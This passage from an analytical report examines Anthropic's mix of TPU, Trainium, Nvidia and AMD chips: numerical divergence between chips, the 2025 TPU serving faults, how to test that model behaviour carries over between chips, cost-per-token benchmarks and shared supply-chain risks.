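The chance of a flip at each token, p, comes to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one flip in n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly 40 to 80 per cent for an answer of 300 tokens and at least 85 per cent for one of 1,000. Long answers will therefore usually differ between chips, even if both chips work perfectly.

### How much the differences matter

A different answer is often just as good. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models on 12 setups that varied the type of Nvidia GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. More than 90 per cent of one small reasoning model's answers to 500 maths problems diverged at some point between setups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across setups was only about 1 percentage point.

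The same model's accuracy varied by 9 points on a maths contest, AIME 2024. The contest has only 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points, so a few different answers can produce a gap that large. When Yuan and colleagues let the model choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts per problem, the variation fell to about 0.4 points. They varied only the number of GPUs and the batch size in that test, but the result suggests that rounding mostly changes individual answers without making them worse overall.

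Fuadi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of vendors, using an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fewer than 10 per cent of token scores were identical to the bit, and only 16 per cent of responses matched in full. The probabilities were much closer. Their average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) was about 0.0002. The chance of any given next token can differ by at most √(KL/2), so the average difference was at most about 1 percentage point.

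For Jais, another model of similar size, the KL divergence was more than 30 times as large, which raises that limit to about 6 points. So sensitivity to the chip depends heavily on the model, and results for small open models can't show how far Claude's probabilities shift. The two GPUs are also several years old, and the study didn't include TPUs or Trainium, whose designs differ from Nvidia's more than AMD's do.

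Such shifts may not show up in test accuracy. Fuadi and colleagues reran Jais on the AMD chip with 32-bit arithmetic, which cut the error in its scores, relative to those from the Nvidia chip, by 43 per cent. Its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, rose only from 60.86 to 61.00 per cent.

The shifts matter more when one model learns from another's probabilities. Fuadi and colleagues trained the same small model twice on a teacher model's output, once with the teacher running on Nvidia chips and once with it running on AMD chips. The two resulting models gave different answers to 431 MMLU questions, about 3 per cent of the test.

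Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to numerical differences, which matters if Anthropic generates attempts on one chip family and updates the model on another. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the lab did not correct for numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them. A standard statistical correction prevented the collapse, as did making the numbers identical. The correction can probably also work with a mix of chip families.

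Forcing every chip to produce identical bits would remove much of the benefit of a mixed pool. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for reproducible inference that requires a single chip architecture. Using 32-bit arithmetic throughout makes answers match much more often, but Zhu and colleagues found that each token then took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. They argue that bit-for-bit agreement is unnecessary if the error stays too small to change the result, but their faster method still added 70 to 120 per cent to the time per token. Cooper and colleagues made the main matrix calculations identical across three generations of Nvidia chips but called doing so across vendors an open problem.

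### The faults of August and September 2025

Software faults can also make answers differ between chips, and they can do much more damage than rounding. The best evidence about Claude is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on three overlapping faults. At the time, Anthropic served Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs.

| Fault | Chips | Models | Share of requests | Dates in 2025 |
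|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Not tied to a chip family | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 18 September |
| Corrupted output | TPU | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not given | 25 August to 2 September |
| Errors in choosing tokens | TPU | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not given | 25 or 26 August to 12 September |

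The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much worse on 29 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The fault affected few requests on the big cloud services, at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

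The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. An optimisation meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

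The third fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Before Claude chooses a token, the software ranks the candidates by probability, which it computes across dozens of chips, and discards the least likely. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but Google's compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens first, and the most probable token could be lost. Anthropic added a workaround.

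In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The bug's appearance also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

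Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It confirmed the bug only in Haiku 3.5, but it also withdrew the new code from Opus 3, after users' reports proved consistent with the bug, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then released them to a small group. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that writes one bad token can still correct the error, reach the right answer and pass the test. The evaluations were also noisy, which made small drops hard to see.

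Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The engineers also failed at first to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would continuously run quality checks on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints.

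InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. The criticism seems fair, since comparing the approximate method with an exact one at many batch sizes would take little effort. But a test that ran the method alone might have missed a bug that depended on the surrounding operations.

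### What the mix of chips contributed

Using several kinds of chip didn't cause the routing fault, which could have happened with identical chips. The other two faults came from software for TPUs, so a company using only Nvidia's GPUs would have avoided them. But a company using only TPUs could have had both, and Nvidia's software can have bugs too.

The mix of chips gave Anthropic more versions of Claude to maintain and test. It also slowed the diagnosis, because the symptoms and their frequency differed by platform and the complaints didn't point to one cause. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers.

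Using several kinds of chip also helped, because neither TPU fault affected requests that ran on Trainium or Nvidia GPUs. Engineers who suspect one platform is faulty can compare it with one that works, and move traffic there if they have spare capacity.

Loading the same model on every server isn't enough to keep its answers consistent. Before these faults, in a comment Willison also quoted, Anthropic's Jason Clinton responded to complaints about Claude 3 by arguing that its quality could not have drifted, because tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran exactly the same software. In August 2025, the servers and their software varied, and Anthropic was changing the software while the models stayed fixed.

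Claude's quality can also fall for reasons unrelated to chips. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three product changes, including a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic said its inference systems were unaffected. Its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Using a broader set, Anthropic later found that an added instruction to be brief had cut performance by 3 per cent on one test. So even after the 2025 reforms, Anthropic's usual tests could still miss a modest drop in quality.

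### Whether a test on one chip holds for another

Before releasing a model, AI companies test it for dangerous abilities and willingness to help with harmful requests. If they test it on one chip family and serve customers from another, the test results hold for customers only if the model behaves the same on both.

If chips differ only in ordinary rounding, average scores probably carry over to within about a point on a large test. A narrow pass is less reliable, especially on a test with few questions or only one attempt at each. The results don't carry over at all if the second platform has a fault. For example, a safety test on Nvidia GPUs in late August 2025 would not have detected corrupted output on TPUs.

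Differences in serving software can also affect answers more than rounding does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five widely used programs for running open models. According to *Grounded Inference* (2026), the choice of program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points on identical hardware. This is partly because the programs have different default settings, which a company can standardise more easily than arithmetic. If Anthropic ran Claude with 8-bit numbers on one chip family and 16-bit numbers on another, it would also be serving a slightly different model on each.

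There is less evidence on safety behaviour. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether batching requests together changes how often models refuse harmful ones. It found no overall effect, but could detect only changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Answers rarely flipped, but those that did went from safe to unsafe more often than the reverse. The experiment varied the batch rather than the chip, but both can change the order in which numbers are added, so similar flips between chip families seem likely.

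### What an adequate test would look like

Finding no significant difference between two chips doesn't show that they are equivalent, because a small test will miss most differences. The tester should first decide how large a difference is acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

Suppose Anthropic wants to show that Claude's refusal rates on two chip families differ by less than 1 percentage point, on prompts that Claude refuses about half the time. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing chips whose rates differ by the full point, and wants chips with equal rates to pass 80 per cent of the time. It would need about 43,000 prompts per family if it used different prompts for each. If it used the same prompts for both, and Claude refused on one family but not the other for 5 per cent of them, about 4,300 prompts would be enough, because prompts with the same result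 on both families add no noise.

When a test for rare faults finds no corrupted answers among n, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A clean run of 500 answers rules out only rates above 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers.

A good test would combine several checks:

- Feed both chips the same text and compare their probabilities for every next token. This gives thousands of measurements from a few documents, and one early flip can't send the texts in different directions. The gap between chips should be about as small as the gap between batch sizes on one chip.
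- Check the step that chooses the token separately. Anthropic's third fault was in this step, so correct probabilities could still have led to wrong tokens.
- Give both chips the same safety prompts and long tasks, repeat each one many times, and count flips toward unsafe answers separately from flips toward safe ones.
- Run all of this on the servers that customers use, with realistic batch sizes, and repeat it whenever the software changes.

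Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards for model implementations" and wants users to get the same quality on every platform. Its stated goal is therefore closer to equal quality than to equal output distributions. It also says that changes to its infrastructure need careful validation across all platforms and configurations. The postmortem doesn't give the size of the difference Anthropic accepts or test results for each chip family. It was published ten months before Anthropic disclosed its use of AMD's chips.

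Outside evaluators also have trouble checking whether answers differ between chips, because companies rarely disclose which chips produced an answer. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosing the hardware used for inference is as important as disclosing the hardware used for training. Without that information, an evaluator can still run the same tests through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, which probably use different mixes of chips. *DiFR* (2025) describes the related problem of checking that a provider is running the model it advertises. Evaluators can rely on an exact match only when the model, software and chip are all fixed, so they have to allow for some numerical noise when a provider uses a mix of chips.

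## Whether using several kinds of chip lowers costs

Using four kinds of chip probably saves Anthropic money on some of its work, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Public benchmarks show large differences in cost between chips, but they don't cover Claude and barely cover two of the four chip families.

### Cost per token

The usual measure is the chip's hourly price divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour:

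cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ millions of tokens per hour

A chip with a lower hourly price can cost more per token. Suppose one hypothetical chip costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.83. A second costs $2 an hour and produces 600 tokens a second, or 2.16 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.93. The second chip would need to produce about 667 tokens a second to match the first chip's cost per token.

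This assumes that the chips are always busy. 22V Research assumed 60 per cent utilisation when it modelled Anthropic's revenue, and at that rate the first chip's cost rises from $0.83 to $1.39.

Cost also depends on how fast each user needs an answer, because a chip that serves fewer people at once answers each of them faster but produces fewer tokens in total. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. At $3 an hour per GPU, that would raise the cost of a million tokens from $0.14 to $4.17.

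The hourly price is the least certain part of the formula. Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs, charged $9.36 an hour for an Nvidia B200 on demand in July 2026, and about $5.35 for "spot" capacity, which is usually cheaper because the provider can take it back. Owning a chip costs much less. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood TPU costs Google $1.03 an hour, including its share of the data centre. Working backwards from their results gives about $1.21 for a large AI company that buys the TPU, $1.73 for one that buys a B200 and $2.26 for one that buys a B300. An hour on a B200 can therefore cost about five times as much rented on demand as owned, a larger gap than most of those between chips.

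### What the benchmarks show

The best public source is InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests continuously on popular open-source software, as Patel, Quilici and Shan explained in *InferenceX v2* (2026). The tests use open models because outsiders can't install Claude on their own chips.

The table gives estimated costs per million tokens for a very large buyer. The Qwen3.5 rows come from Ibarra and colleagues. The rows for agent sessions come from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* (September 2026), and the last row comes from its *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The first row and the B200 figures in the last three rows are calculated from other published numbers.

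| Model and job | Tokens a second per user | TPU (Ironwood) | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia GB300 rack | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, single questions, 8-bit | 20 | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5, single questions, 8-bit | 100 | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, agent sessions, 4-bit | 50 | – | $0.008 | $0.011 | $0.011 | $0.018 |
| Kimi K3, agent sessions, 4-bit | 50 | – | $0.105 | $0.103 | $0.038 | $0.063 |
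| DeepSeek V4 Pro, single questions, 4-bit | 200 | – | $2.14 | $1.41 | $2.10 | Too slow |

The costs are comparable only within a row. A single question has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the cost is spread over both. Dividing the cost by the output tokens alone would raise Ironwood's figure from $0.181 to about $1.63. Agent sessions look very cheap per token because most of their tokens are earlier text that the chips have already processed and stored.

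Ironwood was cheaper than both Nvidia GPUs in the two Qwen3.5 rows, but both sides used 8-bit numbers, which favoured Ironwood because it can't process 4-bit numbers natively. Nvidia still led when its GPUs used 4-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues also found that Nvidia's GB300 racks, with prefill and decode on separate chips, delivered about 30 per cent more per dollar than Ironwood at middling response times, based on Google's internal cost for the TPU. At a customer's cost, the gap would be about 50 per cent.

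AMD's MI355X cost 40 per cent less than the B200 on Kimi K3 but more than twice as much on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It does better in Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), which used rental prices of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. At those prices, the AMD chip is cheaper per token if it runs at more than about 60 per cent of the B200's speed. On Kimi K2.6, it was 14 per cent slower but produced 42 per cent more tokens per dollar. TensorWave, a cloud company that specialises in AMD, hosted the AMD chips in this test.

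The largest gap in the evidence concerns Trainium. When SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark, it planned to add TPUs and Trainium within two months. The first TPU results took eleven months, and the benchmark's cost pages still had no Trainium column in November 2026. Amazon advertised 30 to 40 per cent better price-performance for Trainium2 than for the Nvidia GPUs it then rented out, but that is a vendor's claim and depends on the prices Amazon set for each.

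Companies submit their own results to MLPerf, an older industry benchmark, under common rules. It covers only the chips that somebody enters, and it measures speed rather than cost. Spheron used MLPerf data, among other sources, to estimate that a B200 running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produces about 1,000 tokens a second. At Spheron's own prices, that comes to $2.60 per million tokens on demand and about $1.49 on spot capacity.

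Older chips rank differently again. Aigazine reported a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second per user. Based on rental prices, a million tokens cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood. Part of Ironwood's improvement over the v6e probably comes from better software and from using ownership costs instead of rental prices.

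Software can matter more than the choice of chip. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) cites an InferenceX result in which multi-token prediction cut the cost on GB300 racks from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. With this technique, the model proposes several tokens and then checks them all in one pass.

### Sending each job to the cheapest chip

These differences save money only if a company can send each job to the chip that does it most cheaply. Suppose a company runs both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 in agent sessions, and that each would cost $50 million on B200s. Using the September results:

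- Everything on B200s costs $100 million.
- Everything on MI355Xs costs $149 million.
- DeepSeek on B200s and Kimi on MI355Xs costs $80 million.
- DeepSeek on B200s and Kimi on GB300 racks costs $68.5 million.

Mixing Nvidia and AMD chips saves 20 per cent compared with using only Nvidia's B200s, but the cheapest option combines two Nvidia products. Much of the benefit of using several kinds of chip can therefore come from a single vendor's range.

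The differences can also disappear quickly. The November update of SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* covers GLM 5.2 and 5.3, two open models from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 100 tokens a second per user. In early October, a million tokens cost about $0.062 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.026 on AMD's MI355X. By mid-November, they cost $0.029 and $0.028. A company that bought AMD chips in October for that advantage would have lost nearly all of it within six weeks. SemiAnalysis used the same July price survey throughout, so the change presumably came from software.

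The gaps between chips are probably smaller for Anthropic than these, because it has spent years tuning one family of models for all of its hardware. Assigning work to chips by comparative advantage might raise its output by roughly a tenth, according to the crude estimate given earlier. Its minimum-spend commitments reduce the saving further.

A mixed pool can also save money if Anthropic can send requests to whichever kind of chip has spare capacity, because fewer chips then sit idle. Raising utilisation from 60 to 66 per cent would cut the cost per token by 9 per cent, even if every chip in the pool were equally good at every job.

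Engineering costs reduce these savings. Anthropic hasn't published those costs, but if each extra chip family needed 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, three extra families would cost $600 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the mix cut compute spending by 5 per cent, it would save more than three times the cost of the engineers. A company that spent only $500 million a year on compute would pay more for the same engineers than for its chips.

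The case is harder to make for each chip family separately. If AMD's chips do the same work for 10 per cent less, a team that costs $200 million a year pays for itself only once the chips take over work that would otherwise cost $2 billion a year. TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs probably each do enough work at Anthropic to justify such a team, but AMD's chips might not until the MI450s arrive.

### Whether the option to switch lowers prices

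Anthropic can also save money on chips it never uses, if the threat of switching to them gets it a lower price from another vendor. In the invented example, a customer who could switch freely to the $2 chip would pay at most $3.33 an hour for the faster one, because above that price the slower chip would cost less per token. If imperfect porting made the customer's software run 20 per cent slower on the $2 chip, that limit would rise to $4.17. Better porting therefore lowers the price the faster chip's vendor can charge, even if the customer never switches.

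A year before the IPO, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) made this argument about Nvidia in SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7*. They wrote that the more TPUs the big AI companies buy, the more they save on GPUs. They added that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, which they considered the two best models at the time, ran mostly on TPUs and Trainium, so Nvidia couldn't assume that a leading developer had to buy its chips. Liang similarly concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic's mix of chips puts pressure on Nvidia's pricing power.

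The leverage could work on Google too. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* points out that Google has room to cut its prices by the gap between its own cost and a customer's. By the estimates above, a customer's hourly cost could fall by about 15 per cent, from $1.21 to $1.03, before it matched Google's.

I think the shortage of compute is the strongest objection to the bargaining argument.

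Threatening to switch vendors gains a buyer little when every vendor can sell all it makes, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending shows that it had few options. It spent $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill on short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Anthropic hasn't published the premium, but a 25 per cent premium would account for $1.0 billion of the quarter's bill, or 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent premium for about $1.7 billion, or 17 per cent. Either could cancel out what Anthropic gains from sorting its work among chips.

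During a shortage, the main benefit of using several kinds of chip is probably getting more capacity. Anthropic could use SpaceX's GPUs because its models don't run only on TPUs, and the extra capacity may have been worth its high price if the alternative was turning customers away. The bargaining advantage should matter more once supply catches up with demand, or when Anthropic negotiates contracts for capacity several years ahead.

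### Nvidia's case

Nvidia argues that buyers should look at total cost instead of the price of a chip. Its *Which independent AI benchmarking sources publish token cost efficiency data* (2026) recommends comparing cost per million tokens under realistic limits on delay, and names InferenceX as an independent source. The method is sound, and the same reasoning favours the $3 chip over the $2 one. But Nvidia last updated the page in April, when InferenceX didn't yet include TPUs. By the same measure, Ironwood beat the B200 and B300 in most of the 8-bit tests in September, while the GB300 results support Nvidia.

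The other argument for GPUs is flexibility. SemiAnalysis described a GPU pool as "one liquid resource", because software can move it between prefill, ordinary decode and very fast decode as demand changes. With specialised chips, the buyer fixes the proportions when ordering, and changing them can take months of physical work. SemiAnalysis was writing about chips built for very fast inference, such as those from Cerebras. TPUs and Trainium are much more general, but the argument applies somewhat to Google's newest TPUs, because buyers must decide how many to order for training and how many for inference.

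GPUs also limit a model's design less than TPUs do. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of attention with only 64 numbers in each query. A B200 loses almost no efficiency on this calculation, but Ironwood can use at most a quarter of its 256-wide array for it. Anthropic can choose dimensions that suit TPUs, but those dimensions may also affect Claude's quality and its speed on the other three chip families.

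The flexibility of Nvidia's chips is worth most to companies that run many different models or might want to resell their capacity. Tuning for a cheaper, less flexible chip is most likely to save money when a company runs a few models of its own at enormous scale, as Anthropic does.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's compute costs have fallen sharply relative to its revenue. The half-year figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the quarterly figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Forlini. The first quarter's compute cost was calculated by subtraction.

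| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163 billion | $2.334 billion | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $8.945 billion | 55% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | About $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | About $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | 58% |

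The fall from 201 to 55 per cent is almost no evidence of whether the mix of chips lowers costs, because revenue grew fourteenfold while compute costs grew less than fourfold. If the mix cut Anthropic's compute bill by 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, the bill would otherwise have been about $11.2 billion, or 69 per cent of revenue. Compute costs as a share of revenue would still have fallen by 132 percentage points, instead of 146.

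According to Zinner, Anthropic gives a simpler explanation in the prospectus, which is that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Kahn warned that the same fixed costs would hurt the company if demand weakened. If revenue had been a quarter lower and the compute bill unchanged, the ratio for the first half of 2026 would have been 73 per cent.

The comparison between the two years also lacks a single-vendor baseline. Anthropic was already using Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs before 2025, and was moving to Trainium2 early that year. Meanwhile, it released new models, improved its software and changed its prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Price cuts raise compute costs as a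 share of revenue even if the cost per token stays the same.

Downing reported that less than a third of the first-half bill went to serving customers. If so, that part came to less than $3.0 billion, or 18 per cent of revenue, and most of the possible savings are in research and development. The cost benchmarks above, however, measure only inference. They are still relevant to reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, but they give little idea of which chip is cheapest for a large training run.

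An outsider would need several figures to measure the saving: the cost of running the same Claude model on each chip family, at the same speed and under contracts of similar length, and the cost of the engineers who support each family. Anthropic presumably tracks such costs to decide where to run its work, but it withheld the contract prices that outsiders would need to calculate them.

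## Supply risks that the four vendors share

Two vendors are independent sources of supply if one's failure to deliver doesn't make the other's more likely. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD are only partly independent, because they design their chips separately but rely on the same few companies to make them.

Suppose each of four vendors has a 10 per cent chance of failing to deliver in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that all four fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Now add a 5 per cent chance of an event that stops all four, such as a long halt at a factory they share:

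0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501

The chance of losing all four vendors is now about 5 per cent, roughly 500 times as high as before. Adding a fifth vendor that used the same factory would lower that chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to about 2.5 per cent.

The shared event also means that if one vendor has failed, the others are more likely to have failed too. Each vendor now has a 14.5 per cent chance of failing, but if one has failed, the chance for each of the others rises to 41 per cent.

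Having four vendors still helps in this example. A buyer with one vendor loses its whole supply 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a buyer that splits its orders equally among four. The buyer with four vendors faces at least one failure more often, about 38 per cent of the time, but usually loses only part of its supply. Both buyers lose the same amount on average.

By the contract values calculated earlier, which leave out AMD, TPUs account for 44 per cent of Anthropic's orders, Nvidia's chips for 39 per cent and Trainium for 17 per cent. Even if failures were independent, this would spread the risk only about as well as an equal split among 2.7 vendors.

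### Where the supply chains meet

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main AI chips for all four vendors. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 per cent in 2025, and its share of the most advanced AI chips is much higher.

The vendors also share manufacturing processes. Amazon's Trainium3 is a 3-nanometre chip, as Fortune reported, and so is Nvidia's Rubin. (The number names a manufacturing generation and is not a measurement.) AMD's MI355X has 3-nanometre computing parts, and its MI455X combines 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre parts. To leave TSMC, a vendor would have to redesign its chip for another manufacturer's process, which usually takes more than a year.

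TSMC has begun making some AI chips in Arizona, including Nvidia's Blackwell since October 2025. But the first of those chips had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory on a very densely wired base.

Packaging has sometimes been scarcer than the chips. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80 per cent of demand for CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI chips. TSMC has expanded a great deal since then, but the vendors still compete for the same lines. In 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2026, Broadcom 15 per cent (including Google's TPUs) and AMD 11 per cent.

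All four vendors also depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only three companies make in large volumes. Counterpoint Research put their shares in the second quarter of 2025 at 62 per cent for SK hynix, 21 per cent for Micron and 17 per cent for Samsung, though Samsung has since regained some share. The vendors need nearly the same product. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and AMD's MI355X each use eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM3E, and Amazon's Trainium3 uses four.

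Memory of all kinds was scarce by late 2026. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available capacity. SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers for at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 ‘HBM 공급 제약’ 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명* (전, 2026), on the Korean news site Insight. The contracts usually run for five years.

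A long stoppage in Taiwan would reduce the supply of memory as well as processors. SK hynix has TSMC make the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks, HBM4, and Micron, although American, has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

### Power and grid connections

Finished chips can't be used without a data centre that has enough power. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered sites. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes named energy and compute, including memory, as Anthropic's biggest hurdles.

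The International Energy Agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit the growth of data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the American supply of large power transformers would fall 30 per cent short of demand in 2025.

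Power is a less concentrated risk than manufacturing because Anthropic's capacity is spread over many grids. A failed grid connection in Louisiana wouldn't affect Trainium chips in Indiana or Nvidia GPUs in Norway. But a shortage of electrical transformers could delay all the new sites, whichever chips they use. Anthropic Direct probably reduces the power risk more than the mix of chips does, because it lets Anthropic secure buildings and power before it chooses hardware.

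### What Anthropic tells investors

A few companies, mainly in East Asia, supply the chips and memory behind much of Anthropic's computing power, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic warned in its IPO filing in October that natural disasters and geopolitics threaten chip production in Taiwan, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea and the United States is in short supply (翁, 2026, *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險*). 三立新聞網's *Anthropic力拚11月底掛牌 示警先進晶片高度集中台灣恐衝擊營運* also lists earthquakes and factories already at full capacity among the risks.

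*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the political risks. Anthropic listed military conflict, a blockade, tariffs, trade restrictions and economic coercion around the Taiwan Strait, and said these could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.

The filing also said that American limits on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and other countries have already changed how supply is allocated around the world. Further changes could affect the price and terms of Anthropic's compute. Stricter limits might help Anthropic by leaving more chips for American buyers, while looser ones might hurt it by sending more to China.

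Tariffs could raise the cost of all four chip families at once, because they depend on where a chip comes from and what the buyer does with it. In January 2026, the US government imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced AI chips but exempted those imported for American data centres. Without that exemption, Anthropic would have had little to gain from switching vendors, because all four import chips from Taiwan.

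In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic named SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as the companies that make most HBM, and said it had no assurance that they would produce enough in time. More specific reported risks are that other customers could sign exclusive supply deals or reserve production capacity first, and that the memory makers could change how they divide their output.

The warning about a memory shortage deserves more weight than most risk factors because the shortage has already begun. The chance of a conflict over Taiwan is much harder to estimate, and the example uses 5 per cent only to keep the arithmetic simple.

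### Which failures the mix protects against

| Failure | Does having four vendors help? | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's chip is late | Yes | Nvidia's Blackwell, 2024 |
| One vendor's software has a fault | Yes | The TPU faults in Claude, 2025 |
| One cloud provider has an outage | Yes, with spare capacity elsewhere | Amazon and Microsoft, October 2025 |
| One memory maker falls behind | Partly | Samsung, 2025 |
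| Packaging or memory is scarce everywhere | Perhaps a little | CoWoS in 2023, memory in 2026 |
| TSMC stops production | No | Short stoppages after earthquakes, 2024 and 2025 |
| New sites lack power | No | Microsoft, 2025 |
| A government restricts Claude itself | No | Export restrictions, June 2026 |

Some failures affect only one vendor, as with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Too few of the chips worked because of a design flaw, which Nvidia had to fix before it could produce them in volume. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. TSMC kept making chips for its other customers, so a company that could also use TPUs or Trainium had alternatives. A delay like this can help the other vendors if they are ready to use the production capacity it frees.

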